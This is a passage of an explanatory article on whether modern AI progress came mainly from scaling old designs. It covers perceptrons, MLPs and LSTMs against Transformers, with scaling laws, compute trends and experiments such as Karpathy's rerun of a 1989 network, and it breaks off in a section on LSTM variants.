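# Old neural architectures at large scale: perceptrons, LSTMs, and how far the Transformer departs from recurrence

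## The claim that scale did the work, and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Most of the AI systems that became famous in the 2020s, ChatGPT and its rivals among them, are neural networks of one design, the Transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Neural networks as such are much older. The main designs, by date, are these:

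- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, describes the perceptron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and switches on if the sum passes a threshold. Rosenblatt also had versions with several layers, though only the last layer learned, as Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, points out.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, a procedure that can train every layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is a network of layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function. The procedure itself is older: Schmidhuber dates its first publication to 1970.
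- 1997: Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber publish long short-term memory (LSTM). It is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Gates control what its memory keeps, adds and outputs.
- 2017: Ashish Vaswani and colleagues publish the Transformer. It drops recurrence and uses attention, an operation that lets one position in a text take a weighted average of information from other positions. Layers of attention alternate with MLPs, so every Transformer has the older design inside it.

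Many researchers think that recent progress in AI came mainly from running decades-old methods with far more computing power. This claim can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The historical reading of the claim is that the methods now in use are decades old and became practical only when hardware improved. The counterfactual reading is that LSTMs, or perhaps even plain MLPs, would have achieved similar results given the same growth in computing power. The attributive reading is that most of the measured improvement is due to computing power, and less to better designs or data.

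One of these readings can easily be true while another is false. Someone could build a design entirely from parts known in the 1990s that beats every other design of that period by a wide margin. The historical reading would then be true and the counterfactual one false. Computing power could also account for most of the measured gain, even if it would not have helped an older network that stopped improving early.

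### Training, loss and compute

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the units it feeds. Training starts from random weights. The program runs an example through the network, expresses the error of the output as a single number, the loss, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that helps:

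$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $w$ is any one weight and $\eta$ is the step size the researcher picks. This is gradient descent, which Schmidhuber traces to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847. Backpropagation efficiently computes all the slopes $\partial L/\partial w$ in one backward sweep through the layers. The same loop trains MLPs, LSTMs and Transformers, which is a big part of why people call the methods old.

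For a language model, the examples are text, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on each token in the text is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a loss of $\ln 20$, about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. It measures the same thing on a more readable scale. In this example the perplexity is 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had 20 equally likely tokens to choose from.

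Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. Training a network with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens would take about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

When researchers train one design at several sizes and plot the loss against compute, the points tend to lie close to a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve, usually a power law:

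$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is compute. $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. $A$ sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the removable part shrinks as compute grows. When $\alpha$ is small, even a large increase in compute reduces the loss only a little. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an illustrative value, ten times the compute cuts the removable part by 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

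One way to compare two designs is to measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Suppose the old method needs 100 units and the new one 20. The compute-equivalent gain is then 100/20 = 5, so at 20 units, switching to the new method lowers the loss as much as giving the old one five times the compute. The gain can differ at another loss. At a lower one, the old method might need 10,000 units and the new one 500, for a gain of 20. If the two scaling laws share $E$ and $\alpha$ and differ only in $A$, the gain is $(A_{\text{old}}/A_{\text{new}})^{1/\alpha}$ at every loss. If the exponents differ, the gain changes with scale. If the old method's curve levels off above the target loss, no amount of compute is enough and the gain has no finite value.

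The counterfactual reading depends on whether the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is constant or grows with the budget. With a constant gain of 5, the LSTM would only reach the same results later, whereas with a growing gain it would fall further behind as the budget increased.

The attributive reading depends on the same number. If compute budgets grew 100-fold over some period while a new method brought a gain of 5, the two together equal a 500-fold increase in compute with the old method. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in budgets accounts for about three quarters of that increase. With a gain of 20, its share falls to about 60 percent. So nobody can settle the shares without stating the scale at which they measured the gain.

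### How far training compute has grown

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months after deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, took off in the early 2010s. Over ten years, doubling every 20 months multiplies compute by 64, while doubling every 6 months multiplies it by about a million. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives a steeper rate for cutting-edge systems, around tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. Over those seven years, that rate produces several hundred times as much growth as doubling every 6 months, so estimates of growth depend heavily on which systems one counts.

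Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the increase. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most of this training, doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. That is a 32-fold gain in ten years, and specialised features such as low-precision number formats contributed as much as another factor of ten. To reach a millionfold increase, developers also had to buy many more chips and run them for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, after inflation. The most expensive one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost an estimated 7 billion dollars.

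If compute doubles every six months, going without a constant compute-equivalent gain of 5 means a delay of about fourteen months.

### Sutton, Schmidhuber and Sutskever

The best-known form of the claim comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have been the most effective "by a large margin", because the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. In his account, researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the subject into the program. This helps for a while, but progress then plateaus and a cruder approach based on search or learning overtakes it.

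Sutton's evidence comes from games, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 a computer using massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search and self-play succeeded in Go some 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods called hidden Markov models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

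In every one of these cases, hand-built human knowledge lost. None of them compares one general learning method with another at equal compute, so the essay gives little support to the idea that LSTMs would have done as well as Transformers. If anything, its examples count against that idea, because hidden Markov models were the general, compute-intensive approach in the 1970s and deep networks later displaced them too. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep built-in structure such as convolution (the same small filter applied all over an image) and certain invariances. Sutton recommends methods that "continue to scale with increased computation", but which methods do so has to be found by experiment.

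Schmidhuber, co-inventor of the LSTM, argues in his history, under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", that the recent breakthroughs came from algorithms of the last millennium and would have been impossible without better computers. He estimates that compute has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, or 1,000 times cheaper every fifteen years. In 2001 his group showed that the LSTM could learn artificial languages that hidden Markov models could not, but compute "still had to get 1000 times cheaper" before Google Translate ran on LSTMs in 2016.

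*Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026) goes further, tracing virtually every core building block of today's language models to one Munich laboratory in 1991, when compute was "millions of times more expensive". Its list includes pre-training, distillation (training one network to imitate another) and a forerunner of what researchers now call linear attention. Schmidhuber is an interested party, as he acknowledges in the 2022 history. In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier accepts most of this ancestry but objects to the inference drawn from it. The 2017 paper combined attention, positional information, normalisation, a training recipe and hardware-friendly shapes in a particular way, and that combination is what worked on real text. The historical reading is therefore better supported for the components than for the finished design.

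Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) agrees that most of the parts of deep learning had existed for decades, but attributes their late success to unsuitable hardware. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying large matrices. Ordinary processors are bad at this, and they ran out of memory bandwidth on networks with several layers. GPUs, which engineers had developed for other purposes, happened to be good at it. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* reports that moving to GPUs first sped up training by 5 to 15 times, and by more than 35 times by 2012. That year AlexNet, a deep network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image recognition contest and turned the field towards deep learning. On this account, a network's success depends partly on how well the available chips run it, which a count of operations doesn't measure. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial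 Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls cheap computation the "reductive answer" to why neural networks took fifty years to win, and adds that the 2012 victory also needed many other innovations.

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, bet on scale earlier than most. In an April 2023 talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he said that much progress had come from scaling, most visibly between OpenAI's language models GPT-1 and GPT-3. Both models are Transformers, so the comparison is good evidence of what more compute and data do for a Transformer, but not of what they would do for an LSTM.

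That same year, on the podcast Eye on AI, Sutskever said that Sutton's essay "overstates its case", or at least that its readers do when they conclude that any method will work (transcript in Coconote's *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*). "It matters what you scale." Before deep learning, he said, hardly anyone outside fields like weather and physics simulation had a use for a large computer cluster, because nothing interesting got better with size. He said OpenAI had been training recurrent networks to predict the next word, but they "were not up for the task". The team switched to the Transformer as soon as the paper appeared, because it dealt with the trouble recurrent networks had learning connections across long stretches of text. This is a participant's judgement of recurrent networks at the sizes people could train in 2017. His account doesn't compare the two architectures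 at equal compute.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to rate the step from LSTMs to Transformers just as highly. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes him in 2026 as betting that someone will find another architecture "as big of a gain" as Transformers were over LSTMs.

People can differ over how large a gain must be to count against the claim, and this is partly a matter of taste. In the same interview, Sutskever wondered whether a future "little twist" on the thing being scaled would count as a new idea if it looked simple in hindsight. He also compared models that generate their output piece by piece with models that generate it in parallel, and said that a tenfold gain in efficiency was "huge in practice" but conceptually did not matter. Two people could agree that the Transformer has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 over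 the LSTM, and one could conclude that architecture hardly matters while the other pointed out that nobody in 2020 would have paid ten times as much for GPT-3.

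## Perceptrons: a 1950s idea with modern computing power

Rosenblatt's perceptron adds a constant, the bias $b$, to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the total is above zero:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rosenblatt's learning rule goes through examples whose correct answer $t$ is known. When the output is right, nothing changes. When it is wrong, every weight moves in proportion to its input:

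$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(t-y)\,x_i, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(t-y)$$

If the perceptron output 0 and should have output 1, the weights on the active inputs go up, so the total will be higher next time. If it output 1 and should have output 0, they go down. If some setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule finds one after a limited number of mistakes. A 1962 proof puts the limit at $(R/\gamma)^2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input vector and $\gamma$ is the distance between the dividing line and the nearest example. Every correction moves the weights at least $\gamma$ in the direction of a correct solution but adds at most $R^2$ to their squared length. After $M$ corrections the length is therefore at least $M\gamma$ and at most $R\sqrt{M}$, which gives $M \le (R/\gamma)^2$.

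Rosenblatt's team built a machine based on the idea, the Mark I Perceptron, and demonstrated it publicly in 1960. It had 400 photocells, 512 intermediate units with fixed random wiring to the photocells, and eight output units. Electric motors changed the weights by turning potentiometers. Since only the last layer learned, the machine had at most 4,096 adjustable weights.

### Exclusive-or and the hidden layer

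The guarantee only helps if a correct setting exists, and for some very simple tasks there is none. Exclusive-or is the standard example: the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The four possible inputs put four demands on a single perceptron:

- (0,0) should give 0, so $b \le 0$.
- (0,1) should give 1, so $w_2 + b > 0$.
- (1,0) should give 1, so $w_1 + b > 0$.
- (1,1) should give 0, so $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$.

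Adding the two middle inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Adding the first and the last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These can't both be true, so no weights work, no matter how long the training or how fast the computer. If you plot the four inputs, the two that should give 1 are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

Two hidden units between input and output are enough to compute XOR. The first, $h_1$, switches on when $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$ (at least one input is on), and the second, $h_2$, switches on when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ (both are on). The output unit switches on when $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$.

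| $x_1, x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 book *Perceptrons* made the limits of single-layer networks famous, knew that extra layers could overcome this one. Finding the weights was harder. Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct answer for each unit it trains, and the training data doesn't give one for hidden units. Gradient descent requires only slopes, but a threshold's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the unit's output.

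Backpropagation requires a smooth curve in place of the threshold, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises gradually from −1 to 1. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the outputs of layer $l$ and $\sigma$ for the curve. The forward pass computes, layer by layer,

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l-1)}, \qquad x^{(l)} = \sigma(z^{(l)})$$

The backward pass starts from the loss and works out, for each unit, how much the loss would change if the unit's total $z$ changed slightly. Call this $\delta$. A hidden unit affects the loss only through the units it feeds, so its $\delta$ is the sum of theirs, weighted by the connections and multiplied by the slope of its own curve:

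$$\delta^{(l)} = \sigma'(z^{(l)}) \odot \left(W^{(l+1)}\right)^{\top}\delta^{(l+1)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{(l)}_{ij}} = \delta^{(l)}_i\, x^{(l-1)}_j$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each layer multiplies the error signal by a weight matrix and a slope. If each layer halves the signal, only about 0.2 percent of it reaches the first of nine hidden layers. This vanishing gradient made deep networks hard to train for decades.

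Training several layers is an old idea. Schmidhuber credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Ukraine in 1965, with the first working method for deep MLPs, which grew the network one layer at a time. By 1971 they had a network of eight layers. In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent, and he and a student trained a five-layer network with two trainable layers. Schmidhuber estimates that compute then cost billions of times more than in 2022.

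### Plain MLPs on a graphics card

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested whether the old method only needed a faster computer. They trained five plain MLPs on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The networks had two to nine hidden layers and 1.34 to 12.11 million weights. They used tanh units, small random starting weights and ordinary backpropagation.

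The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 percent. The best earlier results, 0.39 and 0.40 percent, came from convolutional networks, which have knowledge of images built in. A 2003 MLP with one hidden layer of 800 units had an error rate of 0.70 percent. The best network had five hidden layers and the most weights. The one with nine hidden layers and 8.86 million weights did worse, at 0.44 percent, so depth alone does not explain the best network's result.

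Training was about 40 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. The best network still took 114.5 hours to train, but would have taken more than six months without the card. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reported a speed-up of more than 50 times and beat all earlier published methods on MNIST by combining several networks.

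A network with twelve million weights can easily memorise 60,000 images. Cireşan and colleagues prevented this by applying new distortions to the whole training set before every pass. They rotated, sheared and stretched the digits, and added elastic distortions that imitate an unsteady hand. The 1s and 7s got milder rotations because they are easy to confuse. The network rarely trained on the same image twice, which they give as the reason it worked on new digits.

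They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". The experiment shows that an old architecture and an old training procedure could beat everything else on this test in 2010. We can't tell from it how much of that came from hardware, because all five networks also had the distorted images. The two causes are hard to separate anyway, since an endless supply of training images is only useful with enough computing power to process them.

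### Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, provided a cleaner separation in 2022 when he rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. The original was one of the first practical uses of backpropagation. It applied small filters across the image, unlike a plain MLP, and had only 9,760 weights. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a companion paper (LeCun, 1989), describes an architecture "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task".

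The original data are lost, so Karpathy substituted MNIST digits shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The 1989 paper reported a test error of 5.0 percent, and the reproduction got 4.09 percent. Karpathy then added newer methods one after another without changing the network's size, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Set-up | Test error |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
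| Newer loss function (cross-entropy, the loss language models use) | 4.38% |
| … plus a newer optimiser (AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight) | 3.59% |
| … plus training images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| … plus dropout (switching off random units during training) and ReLU units | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with about seven times as many training images | 2.74% |
| All the newer methods and the extra images | 1.25% |

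The newer methods alone removed 61 percent of the errors, the extra data alone 33 percent, and the two together 69 percent. If the two effects were independent, the combined error would have been lower, about 1.07 percent, so they overlap a little. With about 2,000 test images, a difference of a few tenths of a point means little, so the slight worsening in the second row may be noise.

More than half of the improvement from newer methods came with the shifted images. Shifting images is a small version of what Cireşan and colleagues did, and Karpathy described it as simulating a larger dataset. It is listed in the table under method but could equally be listed under data, which would then account for the larger part of the gain.

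The hardware had become about 3,000 times faster. LeCun's group trained the network for three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop needed about 90 seconds without using its graphics processor. Faster hardware alone doesn't make the network more accurate, since the same network trained on the same data makes about the same errors. Researchers could have used the newer methods on a network this size in 1989, when training would have taken almost twelve days instead of three, but they didn't yet know them.

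Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements, though, and thought that significant further gains would require a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer. The exercise separates the effects of method and data for a network of fixed size. It does not show how much a larger network would have gained, which matters most to the claim about compute.

### Larger MLPs on harder images

MNIST is easy, and for years hardly anyone tried plain MLPs on anything much harder. When Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann wrote *Scaling MLPs* (2023), they knew of no published result for a plain MLP on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. They trained MLPs of up to 124 million weights on images of 64 by 64 pixels, first without any extra data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best MLP reached 75.4 percent accuracy, against 93.2 percent for ResNet18, a small convolutional network.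 On ImageNet, the MLP scored 31.7 percent and ResNet18 scored 69.7 percent, though ResNet18 had the advantage of full-resolution images.

Then they pretrained the MLPs on about 12 million labelled images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with some 11,000 classes, and fine-tuned them (trained them briefly) on each test. The largest MLP went through the collection 800 times. By the rule of six operations per weight per example, this took about $7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or roughly 100 hours on one graphics card. The best network of 2010 took about as long on one card but performed only roughly a thousandth as many operations.

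The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 94.2 percent, and to 95.5 percent when it averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. With the same averaging, it reached 82.6 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet it reached 51.5 percent, or 57.9 percent with cleaned-up labels that accept any object in the picture.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can make up for a lack of built-in structure. This is true in a sense on CIFAR-10, where the MLP overtook a ResNet18 trained from scratch, but only after seeing 12 million extra labelled images, 240 times the 50,000 in the training set. On ImageNet, the MLP remained far behind even with the same pretraining.

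The MLPs did follow a scaling law, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 depending on the test. At those rates, ten times the compute removes between about 24 and 55 percent of the removable error. A standard result for Transformers is that model size and data should grow equally fast, so a hundred times the compute should go into ten times the weights and ten times the data. For these MLPs, however, the best split was about five times the weights and twenty times the images. They need the extra images to learn what a convolutional network has built in.

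In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) got much better results from a network that also consists of MLPs. The network cuts the image into patches. One MLP processes each patch, with the same weights for all patches, and another combines information across patches. After pretraining on a private Google dataset of 300 million images, the largest Mixer reached 87.94 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.55 percent for a comparable Vision Transformer (a Transformer that reads image patches as tokens), and Mixer's pretraining took less than half the chip time. A smaller Mixer pretrained only on the public ImageNet-21k reached 84.15 percent, and an even smaller one trained from scratch on ImageNet still reached 76.4 percent.

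Mixer is therefore good evidence that image recognition doesn't need attention, but it isn't a plain MLP. Its patches and shared weights build in knowledge about images, and Tolstikhin and colleagues describe the design as a very special kind of convolutional network. The gap between 84.15 and 51.5 percent after pretraining on the same collection gives only a rough idea of how much this knowledge helps, because Mixer also had sharper images and far more compute. Weight sharing itself increases the compute used by a model of a given size. A plain MLP uses each weight once per image, whereas a Vision Transformer of similar size reuses its weights on every patch and performs about 350 times as many operations.

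*Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) presents a training technique that gives a plain MLP an adjustable amount of built-in structure. Its experiments, all at low compute, suggest that an intermediate amount may work best for mid-sized compute budgets.

A striking recent result for MLPs comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach specified goals without demonstrations. Researchers in this area usually use MLPs of two to five layers. Networks with up to 64 layers performed 2 to 5 times as well as a four-layer network on robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times as well on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. At four layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, at 16 it walked, and at 256 it learned to vault over a wall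 in a maze. Performance on some tasks kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

Extra layers helped only with methods that learn from the robot's own experience without relying on rewards. With several standard learning algorithms, they gave no benefit or did harm. The gain also largely vanished when the network learned from a fixed set of recordings. The inputs suit an MLP well because each observation is a list of at most a few hundred numbers describing the robot and its surroundings, with no grid of pixels whose layout the network would have to learn.

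### What a plain MLP has to learn for itself

A plain MLP takes an image as one long list of pixels. Its design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. A convolutional network's design builds in the facts that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. An MLP has to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of the picture.

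Distorting the training images teaches a multilayer perceptron (MLP) some of the spatial structure of images. An MLP that Bachmann and colleagues pretrained without random crops, flips and blends did worse on CIFAR-10 than one trained with these distortions and no pretraining. The distortions also led the first layer to develop filters that respond to small regions of the image, whereas its weights stayed mostly unstructured without them, even after 12 million images.

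Text poses a similar problem. A plain MLP takes in a passage as a single list of numbers, made by joining those for each token, so it can only handle passages of a fixed length. Each position also has its own weights, so what the network learns about a word in third place doesn't carry over to the same word in seventh place. A thousand tokens of a thousand numbers each make a million inputs, and a first layer of only a thousand units would then need a billion weights. Recurrent networks and Transformers use the same weights at every position, including in the MLP inside each Transformer block, which processes one token at a time.

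An MLP may still be capable of what a Transformer does. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves that MLPs with trainable activation functions, like Transformers, can approximate any continuous function of a context and a query. It concludes that the Transformer's advantage must lie in how well it learns from limited data or how easily gradient descent trains it.

Even that advantage can be slight on small artificial tasks. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) found that MLPs were competitive with Transformers given the same compute when learning a new task from examples in the input. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), an MLP without attention developed the same symbol-like internal mechanisms as a Transformer in all five runs. The MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared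 with about 20,000 for the Transformer.

MLPs do less well on real text. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) trained several small models to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and those with attention performed markedly better per operation. The MLP's samples began to look like words, while the Transformer's had speaker names and line breaks in the right places. Widening the MLP helped less and less. These models were tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how the gap would change with scale.

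### The repairs that made depth work

One objection to describing today's large networks as old networks on new hardware is that they contain fixes the old ones lacked. The four most often cited all keep signals from fading or exploding as they pass through many layers.

- **Weight initialisation** picks starting weights of the right size. If a unit has $n$ inputs of typical size 1, random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$ give a total of about 1 again.
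- **ReLU** (rectified linear unit) replaces the tanh curve with $\max(0, z)$. Its slope is exactly 1 for positive totals, whereas the slope of tanh shrinks towards zero when the total is large.
- **Layer normalisation** rescales the numbers in a layer, for each example, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **Residual connections** add a block's input to its output: $h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$. The error signal can then travel back along the sum without passing through any weights. The LSTM protects its memory over time with a similar addition.

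Cireşan and colleagues offer the best evidence that old networks could work without most of this. Their MLPs had no ReLU, normalisation or residual connections, and their starting weights were drawn uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05. That range was fortunate, because a layer of 1,000 of their tanh units then multiplies a small signal by about 1.04, so the signal passes through nine layers almost unchanged. With weights half as large, less than half a percent of the signal would remain after nine layers.

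Most of the repairs are old as well. According to Karpathy's reading of the 1989 paper, LeCun's group already scaled its initial weights by $1/\sqrt{n}$. Schmidhuber dates ReLU to 1969 and traces residual connections to his own group's work in 1991, though he has a stake in that claim. Layer normalisation, from 2016, is the clear exception. Karpathy found that replacing tanh with ReLU made little difference to the 1989 network, and said that normalisation and residual connections matter mainly in much larger networks.

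Bachmann and colleagues found that an MLP with layer normalisation was the simplest design that trained reliably at every size they tried. Adding residual connections and a wider inner layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 30.2 to 36.2 percent at about 70 million weights, and the scaling exponent on CIFAR-100 from 0.22 to 0.25. These gains are useful, but the simpler network improved with compute at nearly the same rate. Wang and colleagues relied on residual connections, layer normalisation and Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, to train networks with hundreds of layers. Even then, training became unstable at 1,024 layers, and they had to limit the part of the system that chooses actions to 512 layers.

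On the historical reading of the claim, it is hard to call these repairs new algorithms, because they take a few lines of code, add almost nothing to the compute, and leave the weighted sums and gradient descent unchanged. They do count as new algorithms on the counterfactual reading, since the deepest network in these experiments that trained without normalisation or residual connections had nine hidden layers. A researcher in 1990 with a modern data centre would probably have struggled to train anything much deeper. The repairs can't explain the Transformer's lead over the MLP, because they work in both.

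## LSTMs: how the cell works and what large ones achieved

Vanishing gradients also affect recurrent networks, where the error signal fades on its way back through time. The simplest recurrent network computes its new hidden state $h_t$ from the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

For training, the program treats a text of 100 tokens as a network of 100 layers that share the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$, and runs ordinary backpropagation through it. Researchers call this backpropagation through time.

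### Why simple recurrent networks forget

Suppose the right prediction at one point depends on a word 100 steps earlier. To learn this, the error signal has to pass back through all the steps in between. As in an MLP, each step multiplies it by weights and a slope, which for tanh is $1-h^2$. With a single hidden unit and recurrent weight $u$, the effect of the state at step $t-k$ on the state at step $t$ is a product of $k$ numbers:

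$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-k}} = \prod_{j=t-k+1}^{t} u\,(1-h_j^2)$$

If every factor is 0.9, only 0.003 percent of the signal is left after 100 steps. At 0.99, 37 percent is left, and at 1.0 all of it is. At 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold.

An MLP has different weights in each layer, so a layer that shrinks the signal can make up for one that enlarges it. A recurrent network applies the same matrix $U$ at every step, so any tendency to shrink or grow compounds. Growth is easy to control by clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever it exceeds a set length. Clipping doesn't help when the signal vanishes. The network still learns from the last few words, whose signal is strong, but it learns almost nothing about how to use earlier ones. Schmidhuber dates the discovery of this problem to June 1991.

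### One step through the LSTM cell

The LSTM has a second set of numbers beside the hidden state, the cell state $c_t$, and it changes the cell state mainly by addition. In the form most people use today, one step is:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{candidate}\\
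c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1, so each gate sets the fraction of a signal that passes through. The candidate has the same formula as the entire simple network. An LSTM layer has four sets of weights where the simple network has one, so it has four times as many weights for the same number of units.

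Suppose a cell tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. An opening mark has set it to 2.0, and the next word is ordinary.

1. The forget gate is 0.99, so the cell keeps 1.98 of its 2.0.
2. The candidate is 0.5 but the input gate is only 0.02, so the word adds 0.01.
3. The new cell state is 1.99.
4. The output gate is 0.9, so the rest of the network receives $0.9 \times \tanh(1.99)$, or about 0.87.

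At the closing quotation mark, the forget gate should drop to nearly 0 and empty the cell.

Along the direct path between $c_{t-1}$ and $c_t$, backpropagation multiplies the error signal only by $f_t$, with no weight matrix or tanh slope. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 passes back 37 percent of the signal over 100 steps. The network can learn to set the gate differently for each cell and each token. Signals that go through the gates and the hidden state can still vanish.

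The LSTM of 1997 had input and output gates but no forget gate. Its cell state was $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$, which multiplies the previous state by exactly 1, so the network had no way to clear its memory. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 2000. A forget gate below 1 shrinks the signal at every step, which brought back some of the old problem. If the gate's bias $b_f$ starts at 0, the gate starts at about 0.5, and only a millionth of the signal is left after 20 steps. A common remedy is to start the bias at 1, which puts the gate at about 0.73 and leaves 0.2 percent. Training has to raise the gate further, and a gate of 0.99 requires an input to the $\sigma$ of about 4.6.

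The original training method also used only part of the gradient. Alex Graves and Schmidhuber first trained the cell with the full gradient in 2005. The design used in later systems therefore dates from 2005, not 1997 as people usually say, though it is still older than the hardware that made it famous.

### Eight attempts to improve the cell

Many researchers have tried to improve this design. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard cell with eight variants, each with one change. They tested all nine on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales, with 200 runs for each pairing of cell and task and randomly chosen step size, network size and other settings. The 5,400 runs took almost 15 years of processor time.

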